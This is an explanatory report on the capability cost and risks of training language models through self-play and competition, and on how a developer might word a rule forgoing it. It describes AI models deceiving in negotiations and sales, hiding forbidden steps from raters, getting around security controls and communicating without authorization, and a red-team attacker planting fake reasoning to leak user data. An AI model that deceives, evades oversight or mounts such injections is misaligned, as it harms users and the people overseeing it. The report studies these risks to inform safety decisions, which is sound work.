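# Forgoing competitive training of AI models when rivals may not: the capability cost, the effect on risk, and disclosure

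## Competitive training and the case for forgoing it

Competitive training rewards an AI model for doing better than an opponent, which may be a copy of the same model, a different model or a simulated person. Programs that play Go and chess better than any human learned largely in this way, and in the past few years researchers have begun to apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Some people who work on AI safety worry that a model that learns to win may also learn to deceive and seek power, and that a general-purpose model could carry those habits into its other work.

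A developer who shares the worry can choose abstention, which means deciding, under a stated rule, not to use competitive training for its general-purpose models. Abstention carries an alignment tax, which is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up by choosing a safer method over the best unsafe one. Suppose a month of competitive training would raise a model's score on some test by ten points, and the best other use of the same month and money would raise it by seven. The tax is then three points, because the developer who abstains can still gain the other seven.

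Even a small loss of capability can matter in a racing industry, where developers set their pace and methods partly in response to their rivals and expect to lose users, influence or technical lead if they fall behind. AI is such an industry. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*, wrote of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic working towards self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. A developer that forgoes competitive training may make its own models safer but still lose ground to a rival that takes less care.

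### From predicting text to beating an opponent

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The developer feeds it a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The model picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but at this stage it is only imitating the writing it was trained on.

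Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The developer sets a task, the model makes several attempts, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward. An update then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the better attempts. The task, the tools and the scoring rule together form an RL environment. *RL for LLMs*, a set of teaching slides by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that produced 16 answers to each question during RL. The update favours answers that score above their group's average. The 16 attempts do not really compete, because whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct does not depend on the other 15.

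When a training environment includes an opponent, the reward for an action can depend on what the opponent does. A bluff in poker, for example, earns a reward if the other player folds and loses money if they call. What the model learns therefore depends on its opponent, and it can gain from the opponent's mistakes, including mistakes it induced.

Developers have a practical reason to want competitive training. Ordinary RL needs tasks with checkable answers, which people have to write or collect. Where no checkable answer exists, developers often use a second language model as the judge. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* that such judges are expensive, noisy and open to exploitation by the model being trained. They instead trained models on social games, in which players talk, coordinate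 with teammates and work out who holds which hidden role. The rules of these games determine who wins, so no judge is needed.

### One round of self-play

In self-play, a model competes against a copy or earlier version of itself, or sets tasks for one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, miniature poker and a simple negotiation game in *SPIRAL*.

One model plays both sides of the game, and a prompt specifies which side it is playing. On each turn, the model reads the board, writes out some reasoning and names a square. A game program then updates the board and passes the turn. The program gives rewards only when the game ends, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for both in a draw. The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

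The update has to get round an oddity. The same model has just won and lost, so its average reward over the two seats is zero however well or badly it played, and there is nothing to increase. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, a system that builds on SPIRAL, set out the solution: treat each seat in turn as the learner, hold the other seat's moves fixed as if they were part of the environment, and add the two updates together. For a seat that finished with reward $R$, the update is proportional to

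$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigned to the moves it made from that seat, and $b$ is a baseline that estimates the usual reward for that seat. Training makes those moves more probable if $R$ is above $b$ and less probable if it is below.

The baseline corrects for the advantage of moving first. Suppose the first player's average reward is +0.3 and the second's is −0.3. A first player who wins then has $R - b = 0.7$, and the losing second player has −0.7. After a draw, both players receive a reward of 0, but the first player's moves become slightly less probable (−0.3) and the second player's slightly more probable (+0.3). When Liu and colleagues trained without a separate baseline for each player, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 updates.

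In the next round, the updated model plays both sides. Its opponent can now use any trick that won the last round, so the model has to learn to counter it. The opponent is therefore never far too strong or too weak, and the difficulty rises without anyone writing harder problems. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum. A model trained against an opponent that never changes can instead learn to exploit that opponent's habits.

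None of this requires a large laboratory. Liu and colleagues ran 400 updates on eight high-end GPUs. Their main constraint was the number of games, which people had written by hand. Li and colleagues eased this constraint by having a language model write 26 more. The generated code determines only which moves are legal, what happens next and who has won; it cannot alter the code that assigns rewards. A second model writes its own version of each game from the same rules, and the system discards the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes.

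Models can also be trained competitively on tasks that don't look like games. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba and colleagues, 2025) has one model alternate between a Challenger, which writes queries, and a Solver, which answers them. The Solver is trained to raise the reward for its answers, and the Challenger is trained to lower it by writing harder queries. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to programming, with a single model both planting bugs in real software and repairing them. The planter gets −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a bug that all repair attempts fix or that none do. Otherwise it gets $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, so its reward is 0.82 if one attempt in ten succeeds and 0.1 if half do. The game is competitive because the planter's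 reward rises as more repairs fail, but it is not zero-sum because the planter is penalized if they all fail.

### What self-play did for games

Self-play is much older than language models. Gerald Tesauro used it in the 1990s to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games of Go and then by playing itself. Its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi through self-play, starting with only the rules. The history in *SPADE* (2026), another paper on self-play for language models, also includes OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2; AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II; and debate, a 2018 safety proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge assess their claims.

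That record might lead one to expect the same of language models. Brown drew the parallel in a June 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. AlphaGo first learned from human data, then got extra computing time to think about each move, and then played itself until it was far beyond human level. He said language models had taken the first two steps but not the third.

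Brown doubted that the third would carry over so neatly. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play converges on a minimax strategy, one that on average will not lose to any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing at random. A developer wants such a strategy for Go, but often not for tasks outside two-player zero-sum games. When Brown worked on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, the approach that had won at poker failed, because a Diplomacy player needs allies and has to adapt to them. He expected "really weird behavior" from the same kind of self-play in mathematics. If he is right, a developer that forgoes competitive training gives up less capability than AlphaGo's history suggests. SPIRAL and GameSmith both found that practice at small zero-sum games improved their models' scores on reasoning tests, which is some evidence against his view.

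### Ngo's argument and the reply from honesty

When GPT-3 was the natural example of a language model, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that multi-agent training was one of the most likely ways people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one of the most dangerous. Multi-agent training is a wider category than competitive training because it also includes cooperation.

Ngo thought it likely because of how humans evolved. Competition with other humans supplied a stream of challenges at about the right difficulty, the same kind of curriculum that AlphaGo and OpenAI Five depended on. Cooperation gave people a use for language and let them accumulate skills and knowledge over generations. But humans can also deceive and manipulate, and they often want power. Ngo found it plausible that competition with other humans produced many of these dangerous traits. An AI that had only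 learned to answer questions or do other limited tasks might be safer and less inclined to pursue its own goals.

He also doubted that the usual safety methods would work. Most of them rely on choosing a safe reward, but when several agents train together, the reward is a poor guide to what they will learn. Evolution, for example, selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet they developed language. A game may contain nothing that resembles the work people want from an AI, so it is hard even to specify good behaviour in it. Later training on real tasks might not remove motives the model acquired in the game.

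Ngo did not present this as settled. He thought the ideas deserved investigation but did not believe all of them were true as stated. The doubt he spelled out concerned a different claim, about catastrophe from interactions among many well-aligned AIs after release. He also wrote, in favour of multi-agent training, that it might make new safety techniques possible, such as teaching agents to learn a group's norms.

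The argument is an analogy with evolution, and one reader of Ngo's piece questioned its weak point, asking why multi-agent training should produce only one of honesty and deception when the same evolutionary process produced both. A second reader answered that honesty evolved because groups do better when their members can make believable commitments, or when lying hurts the liar. This reader thought several agents learning together might face that pressure, but that the conditions for it are fragile, and expected deception to win by default. The first reader replied that multi-agent training might well include some selection between groups.

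The second reader cited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who worked out when a gene for self-sacrifice can spread. In his example, a gene makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of death. If the child is the carrier's own, there is an even chance that it has the gene too, so five copies are saved for each one lost. If the child is a first cousin, the advantage almost disappears. This kind of altruism can spread only if it benefits close relatives.

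Haldane's condition seems to fail in two-player self-play, even though the players share every parameter and so are more closely related than any siblings. The update credits each player only with its own result, and one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Their kinship therefore has no effect, and a lie that wins a negotiation becomes more probable. Poker and negotiation give players something to lie about, unlike tic-tac-toe. The reply from honesty has more force for team games like those of He and colleagues, where a player gains when teammates can trust what it tells them, although games with hidden roles can also reward fooling the other side. The first reader also asked whether AIs would be honest with people even if they learned to be honest with one another.

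### Who trains language models this way

*GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that finds weaknesses in other models before release. OpenAI trained it through self-play RL against a varied set of defender models. The attacker was rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, but has used it or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3. A developer that gave up every form of competitive training would also lose this tool for making its models safer.

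It is less clear whether OpenAI's general-purpose models learn by competing. Brown, who leads the company's multi-agent team, said in the June 2025 podcast that the team was interested in "both the collaborative and the competitive aspect" and declined to describe its methods. That October he told a class at Berkeley that language models did not yet have the self-play step, according to the course notes *Lecture 06* (2025). By September 2026, in Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), he was describing multi-agent work as a way to apply more computing power in parallel. The example discussed was a system of 10,000 agents that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Those agents were cooperating on a task, but the example does not show how they had learned to cooperate.

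Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes close to recommending what Ngo feared. It calls for environments that exert "the kinds of social pressure that evolution exerted on us", because stronger intelligence alone does not make agents coordinate well. The phrase refers more to norms and reputation than to beating an opponent. The paper does not state whether Anthropic now trains its model, Claude, in such environments.

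The remaining evidence is research by company staff. Most of the team behind the bug-planting study worked at Meta, and they trained a research model rather than a product. SPIRAL has authors at Sea AI Lab, and GameSmith has one at LIGHTSPEED, a Tencent studio; both teams worked mainly with small open models. These papers show that people inside the companies know how to do competitive training and think it worth trying, but they are weak evidence about what goes into any company's main product.

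A developer that forgoes competitive training cannot assume its rivals lack the tools for it, because the tools are public. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL* announced that the company's training software now supports self-play, with a poker environment among the ready-made examples. Prime Intellect expects self-play to become an important technique for advancing frontier AI.

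## Deciding which training to rule out

A developer that forgoes competitive training has to write down which training it rules out. "No competitive training" is too vague to apply. Much ordinary training already compares one answer with another, and OpenAI uses a competing model to make its products safer. A carelessly written rule could ban both practices and still allow training that teaches a model to bluff.

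Whether to rule out a training run depends mostly on who the opponent is, how the players' payoffs relate, what skill winning requires, and whether the developer releases the model that competes.

The opponent in competitive training can be a copy of the model, as in SPIRAL's board games, or a different model. It can also be a simulated person, such as a customer played by a language model in a practice negotiation. Training against simulated people is the most worrying kind, because a trick that works on a simulated customer may also work on a real one.

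Payoffs can be zero-sum, shared or mixed. When a team shares its payoff, nobody gains from a teammate's failure. Two negotiators have mixed payoffs, since both lose if they fail to agree but each wants the better price. Whether a game is zero-sum is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, since a negotiation with mixed payoffs leaves far more room for lying than zero-sum tic-tac-toe.

The skill needed to win bears most directly on Ngo's worry about deception and power-seeking. Board games reward calculation, while other contests reward bargaining, persuasion or breaking into a system. A developer sets the rules but often learns only afterwards how the model won. For example, an environment meant to teach fair bargaining may reward a model for lying about the lowest price it would accept.

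A model that has learned to attack does less harm if it isn't released, because outsiders can't use it. Safety training, where developers have the best reason to use an opponent, shows how much the harm depends on release.

### When one model attacks and defends

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, turned it into a self-play game called Self-RedTeam. (The lead author is not the Liu of SPIRAL.)

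A round starts with a plain request, either harmful or harmless. The model first plays the attacker and rewrites the request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. The same model then plays the defender and answers the rewritten request without seeing the original. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

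The defender earns a reward for a harmless answer, and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. It loses the same amount for getting either wrong, and the attacker receives the opposite of the defender's reward. Both roles also earn a small reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the meaning of the original request. Training both roles updates the same parameters. The team also mixes in ordinary conversations so that the model stays good at chatting.

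Liu and colleagues motivate the design with a theorem. They prove that in any Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. Suppose the judge scores an unsafe answer −1 and a safe answer, including a refusal, 0 or more. If the defender answered even one prompt unsafely, the attacker could force the score down to −1 by sending that prompt every time. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score would also be −1. But the defender could then raise the score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this could not be an equilibrium.

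The proof requires the attacker and defender to have exactly opposed payoffs. An attacker with some other goal might have no reason to send the prompt that the defender handles badly, so the weakness could remain. *MAGIC* (2026), which defines the two players' rewards separately, uses a stricter equilibrium in which the defender must give its best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

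The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as the final version of the Self-RedTeam paper states. "Safe" means only that the judge would rate the answer safe. By the end of training, nearly 100% of the defender's answers in the game were harmless, but the largest trained model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised harmful requests.

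The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. The paper's first version, from June 2025, reported a 65.5% advantage on WildJailbreak over a defender trained on fixed attacks. The final version reports an average advantage of 17.33% over such a defender across 11 measures, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an open model. It also reports reductions of about 95%, but those are relative to the model before any of this training.

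A developer deciding whether to forgo self-play should compare it with training on fixed attacks, which it would use instead. In the final version's results, the Qwen model initially gave harmful answers to 74.2% of WildJailbreak requests. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%, about a quarter lower than with fixed attacks.

More than half of the 17.33% average comes from one test of undisguised harmful requests, where the failure rate fell from 0.3% to zero. Without that test, the published rates give an average of about 9%.

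Self-play did produce more varied attacks. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The finished model has practised both roles, which complicates an abstention rule because a company that released it would be releasing a model that had learned to write attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains a single set of parameters in both roles, with opposed rewards.

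If the two roles share parameters, their updates could also cancel out. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured this on a scale where −1 means the updates point in exactly opposite directions and 0 means they are unrelated. The average over 500 episodes was −0.008, which is statistically significant but tiny. A better reason for separating the roles is what the released model has learned to do.

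### When the attacker is a separate model

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that a model can't be a safe defender if it can write harmful attacks when prompted.

They also reject zero-sum payoffs, because an attacker that earns whatever the defender loses can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to decline. Their attacker is instead rewarded for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, so provoking gibberish gains it nothing. When the request is harmful, the attacker is rewarded if the defender complies, and the defender is rewarded for offering safe, related information. When the request is harmless, the attacker is rewarded if the defender declines, and the defender is rewarded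 for helping. The judge picks the better of two answers, which language models do more reliably than giving scores.

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. General ability changed little. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, also became much safer on the same test, but its compliance with harmless requests that looked suspicious fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

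Paulus and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to improve. They repeated the Qwen training with an attacker that learned only to produce the right format. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell to 16.6%, compared with 8.5% in the original training. On HarmBench, another public test, they fell to 5.1%, compared with 4.7%. A learning attacker helped, but most of the improvement came without one. The choice of judge mattered more on both tests. With a judge that scored answers one at a time, the failure rate on WildJailbreak was 30.8%.

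OpenAI's GPT-Red uses separate models at a much larger scale. It specializes in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI states clearly that it trained GPT-Red and its defenders against each other. In each round, the system selects a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender before it submits an attack, and an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place, and RL updates both models. OpenAI describes the rewards as "typically asymmetric", so this isn't a strict zero-sum game either.

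OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then used it to write attacks for training its product, GPT-5.6. On this account, GPT-5.6 learned from the output of GPT-Red's competitive training without taking part in it.

GPT-Red's methods show why OpenAI keeps it away from users. In one case, it planted a search result that imitated the defending model's private reasoning and cited a made-up policy. The defending model took this text for its own earlier thinking and ran a command that leaked simulated user data.

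OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra's training as a continuation of this approach, with "adversarial training with an automated red-teaming agent". It does not specify whether the attacker was still learning while Astra trained. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18.

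The improvement was smaller on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The two models differ in many other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of the red-teaming.

### Cases that test the rule

Training in which a model writes its own tasks is competitive if the task writer is rewarded when the solver fails, as the bug planter is in the study by Wei and colleagues. The bug planter also learns to write bugs that are hard to fix, a skill close to sabotage.

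A developer could instead give the task writer a reward of $4s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. This reward is highest when half the attempts succeed, so it favours harder tasks for a solver that is doing well and easier ones for a solver that is struggling. Paulus and colleagues object to shared parameters in safety training, but accept that self-play may make sense when a teacher model sets mathematics problems for a student model. To avoid the question, the developer can reward the writer only for producing valid and varied tasks, then discard those that turn out too easy or too hard.

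Debate, in which copies of a model argue before a judge, looks bad on most of the four properties, since it is zero-sum and persuasion can decide the result. Supporters hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy. But if the judge is easy to fool, debate training rewards fooling it. A developer can't tell from the wording of a rule which will happen, so one that wants to use debate should exempt it by name and test whether honest arguments win.

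In prover-verifier training, one model writes solutions and another, usually weaker, learns to check them. A prover rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepts is cooperating with the checker. Some versions add a "sneaky" prover, which is rewarded for getting wrong solutions accepted so that the checker can learn to catch them. The sneaky prover is learning to deceive, but it can be a separate model that the developer never releases. A rule can therefore permit the method as long as the released model is not trained as the sneaky prover.

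Agents on a team that share one reward are not competing with each other, although Ngo's wider concern about multi-agent training may still apply to them. A bonus for the best contributor would make them compete. A method's name does not reliably show whether its agents compete. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues describe an attacker, a defender and an evaluator as a collaborative framework, even though the attacker's job is to produce prompts that test the defender.

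Imitating recorded games isn't competitive training if the model only learns to predict the moves and gets no reward for winning. Banning such imitation would be impractical, because ordinary pretraining text includes chess games and accounts of negotiations. But allowing it would let a developer train a separate model to win negotiations, then teach the released model to copy recordings of its best performances. The released model would learn the same tactics without competing. GPT-5.6's training with GPT-Red was different because GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks, not to write them.

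### Drafting the clause

A broad clause might read:

> We will not train any model with a reward that depends on the actions of another model, a copy of itself or a simulated person.

This clause covers every contest described above, but it also bans cooperation between agents and practice conversations with simulated customers. It bans using a language model as a judge, since the reward then depends on the judge's output. It would also rule out GPT-Red and training a product to resist its attacks. The clause still permits the imitation loophole, because copying recorded behaviour involves no reward.

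A narrow clause might read:

> We will not release a general-purpose model that we have trained by self-play on zero-sum games.

This clause allows GPT-Red and cooperative training. It bans tic-tac-toe, which is probably harmless, but allows a model to practise manipulating simulated people or to compete against a different model. It also allows bug planting, because the payoffs are not zero-sum. It is unclear whether the clause covers Self-RedTeam, whose main rewards are exactly opposed but whose extra reward terms for format and meaning are not, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could avoid the clause by adding a small bonus for tidy formatting to any zero-sum game.

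A better clause would name the behaviour that earns the reward:

> We will not reward a general-purpose model for making another model, a copy of itself or a simulated person fail or lose. We will not train it to imitate a model we rewarded this way. We may train a separate model to attack ours, and train ours to resist it, provided we never release the attacker.

| Training | Broad clause | Narrow clause | Third clause |
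|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe by self-play | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Planting and repairing bugs with one model | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| Self-RedTeam, with one model in both roles | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids |
| A separate, unreleased attacker | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Debate between copies | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Agents that share one reward | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
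| A language model as judge | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Imitating a competitive model's wins | Allows | Allows | Forbids |

The third clause lets the attacker keep learning while the product trains against it. Evidence from Paulus and colleagues suggests that requiring a fixed attacker would make the product somewhat less robust. It would also do little about the original worry, because the product is rewarded for resisting manipulation and doing its job, which encourages deception less than the attacker's training does.

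This clause still bans training on harmless board games, because exempting them would require judging what a model learns from each one. It also misses some persuasion. A simulated customer who agrees to buy something hasn't necessarily lost, so a developer could still reward a model for every sale. A developer who is also worried about persuasion has to name it separately in the clause.

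## Estimating how much risk competitive training adds

A developer that gives up competitive training will spend the time and money on other training, which may also do harm. Abstaining therefore prevents only the harm that competitive training would do beyond that of its substitute, the best non-competitive training the same budget would buy. Suppose a model lies in 3% of test conversations before either kind of training, 8% after competitive training, and 6% after the substitute. Competitive training adds five percentage points of lying, but abstaining avoids only two of them because the substitute adds three.

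Ngo's comparison with human evolution gives a reason to expect competitive training to add risk, but no way to estimate how much. To measure this, researchers would have to train copies of one model equally hard with and without an opponent, then test both for dishonesty. The best-known training experiment compares models only before and after competitive training, so the five points it measures may not all be due to competition.

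### Winning over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics products from their Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. An audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two messages and chose between them.

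Both training methods changed the models' weights. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same source and the audience votes for one. The model then learns to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages written from 1,024 new sources per task. In the sales task, it looked for unfair or deceptive claims. In the other two, it looked for "disinformation", defined as any number or statistic in the message that was not in the source. The table gives the share of messages it flagged beside the gain in win rate, meaning how far the trained model's share of votes against the original model exceeded 50%.

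| Task and model | Flagged before training | Rejection fine-tuning: gain, then flagged | Text feedback: gain, then flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | +0.08 points, 1.43% | +0.52 points, 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | +6.26 points, 2.41% | +5.93 points, 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | +2.41 points, 6.97% | +3.04 points, 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | +4.16 points, 6.41% | +4.87 points, 6.41% |
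| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | +5.44 points, 3.97% | +7.51 points, 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | +2.82 points, 6.64% | +2.43 points, 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, which amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but sold hardly any better. In the election task, the share of statements with populist language rose by one to three percentage points, from about a quarter.

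The paper's abstract pairs gains and harms from different training runs, which makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%, which is smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the same messages. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's disinformation figure.

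Some of these effects are also very small. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen made about five more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels against their own on ten flagged and ten unflagged messages per category, and the labels mostly matched. Twenty messages are too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent, which would be larger than the increase in Qwen's deceptive pitches.

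When El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place, the models' average gains were at least as large. The harms were less consistent. Deceptive marketing rose by an average of 18.0% and populism by 19.3%. Disinformation did not change on average in elections. On social media it rose by 9.2%, compared with 71.1% for the first audience.

El and Zou instructed the models in every prompt to stay faithful to the source, but dishonesty still rose in most cases. The models had these instructions both before and after training, so the results don't show how much the instructions helped.

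A test with 38 people found a similar sales gain. In 925 choices between pitches from the original Llama and from Llama trained with text feedback, they preferred the trained model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% for the simulated customers. The participants chose the pitch that made them more likely to buy and did not judge its honesty, so the test supports the finding on sales but not the finding on harms.

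El and Zou did not train a comparison model without competition. Such training would be hard to distinguish from theirs, since ordinary chatbot training also picks the better of two answers. The harm may have come from the audience's taste for exaggeration. A model trained on customers' ratings of one pitch at a time could have learned the same exaggerations without a rival, and a ban on competitive training would not have prevented that.

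### Competition without training

Two other experiments put models in competition without changing their weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built the Bidding Arena to study how agents adapt. Two agents bid for a client's contract, and each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client sees only what the bidders say, while an auditor also sees the profiles and counts the false claims. GPT-4o plays both the client and the auditor.

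Ying and colleagues had AI agents reflect on a session and then rewrite their own written instructions. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 50 scenarios. When the prompt did not mention deception, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48% after one revision. The share of an agent's turns that contained deception rose from 36–64% to 48–78%.

The agents were already deceptive before they revised anything, with at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions, depending on the model. After the revision, the range was 90–98%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rival strategies cannot displace once it has spread, but a single revision is not enough to test that.

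Ying and colleagues also steered some agents' reflections towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract and used deception in about 40% of its turns, although it made more separate false claims per session than after unguided reflection. Deceptive strategies transferred better to new scenarios. When the researchers tested strategies from one scenario in nine others, Qwen won all nine with a deceptive strategy and about two-thirds with an honesty-guided one.

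In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) created competition with a prompt alone. Four leading models debated a question, either normally or after being told that the debate was zero-sum and the loser would be removed from the platform. On persuasive essays, the competitive prompt lowered a factuality score (from 0 to 1) from 0.50 to 0.26 and raised a score for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery from 0.27 to 1.18. On difficult search questions, it lowered accuracy only from 0.24 to 0.20.

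Ma and colleagues undid part of the damage by adding an impartial judge to comment on each round. Factuality on the essays recovered to 0.36 and the behaviour score fell to 0.71, but accuracy on the search questions dropped further, to 0.10.

This experiment has a non-competitive condition, but it tests how a prompt affects a finished model, and the prompt combined competition with a threat. Forgoing competitive training would not prevent either result, because a customer can put any released model into a contest, or let it rewrite its own instructions after each sale, however the developer trained it.

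### Dishonesty without an opponent

Ordinary RL can also reward bad behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) described how models had got around security controls during internal tests, after which the company paused some of its training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the main model involved, it found that the model had increasingly used unintended methods to complete its tasks and that training had reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the later behaviour, and its explanation does not involve any contest between models.

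OpenAI also believes that unauthorized communication between its agents began as a generalization from cooperative multi-agent training, which a rule against competitive training would still allow. The two cases show that serious misbehaviour can arise without an opponent, but they don't show how often it does, because neither explanation is based on a controlled comparison.

Controlled experiments on smaller tasks give similar evidence. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), RL for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% on all three tasks. The raters saw only part of the agent's work, so an agent could get a higher reward by taking useful but forbidden steps where they couldn't see. A method proposed in the paper brought deception close to zero while keeping real task success high.

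*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when RL teaches a model to bluff. In its setup, a model reads a short program and calls it correct or buggy. Calling it correct earns a reward $b$ without any check, because tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs. Calling it buggy earns $r$, but only if the model also supplies an input that makes the program fail, which it manages with probability $p$.

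On a buggy program, then, the bluff always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. RL reinforces whichever pays more, so honesty should survive if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

If the model finds a working input 70% of the time and a bluff earns 1, the honest answer has to earn more than about 1.43. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, covering programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run that started above the threshold ended in general bluffing. In some runs that started slightly below it, the model also stayed honest, because it got better at proving its honest answers before bluffing became general.

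Rewarding honesty much more heavily created a different problem. When $pr/b$ was 3, both programming models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from the internal activity of a model that had begun to bluff, so the model had not simply become worse at the task.

In a contest, training will favour lying about a rival offer if the lie wins negotiations more reliably than an honest argument does. An opponent that is also learning may get better at detecting lies, which reduces the reward for lying, or it may give the model more opportunities to find new lies. Competitive training could therefore be more or less harmful than training against a gullible simulated customer who never changes.

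### Whether dishonesty leaves the game

Bluffing is harmless if a model does it only at poker, so developers need to know whether training on bluffing or bargaining makes the model less honest in its other work.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over groceries. The buyer and seller each had a secret price limit, and the gap between the limits was the surplus they could share. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. GPT-5.2, which was given both limits, scored honesty in the conversations from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even at the negotiator's own expense).

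Training only the buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus and lowered the buyer's honesty score by 0.35. Training only the seller raised prices by up to 47% of the surplus and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. In self-play, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 or 0.43, depending on the training method, while the buyer's changed less. Self-play also led to fewer deals.

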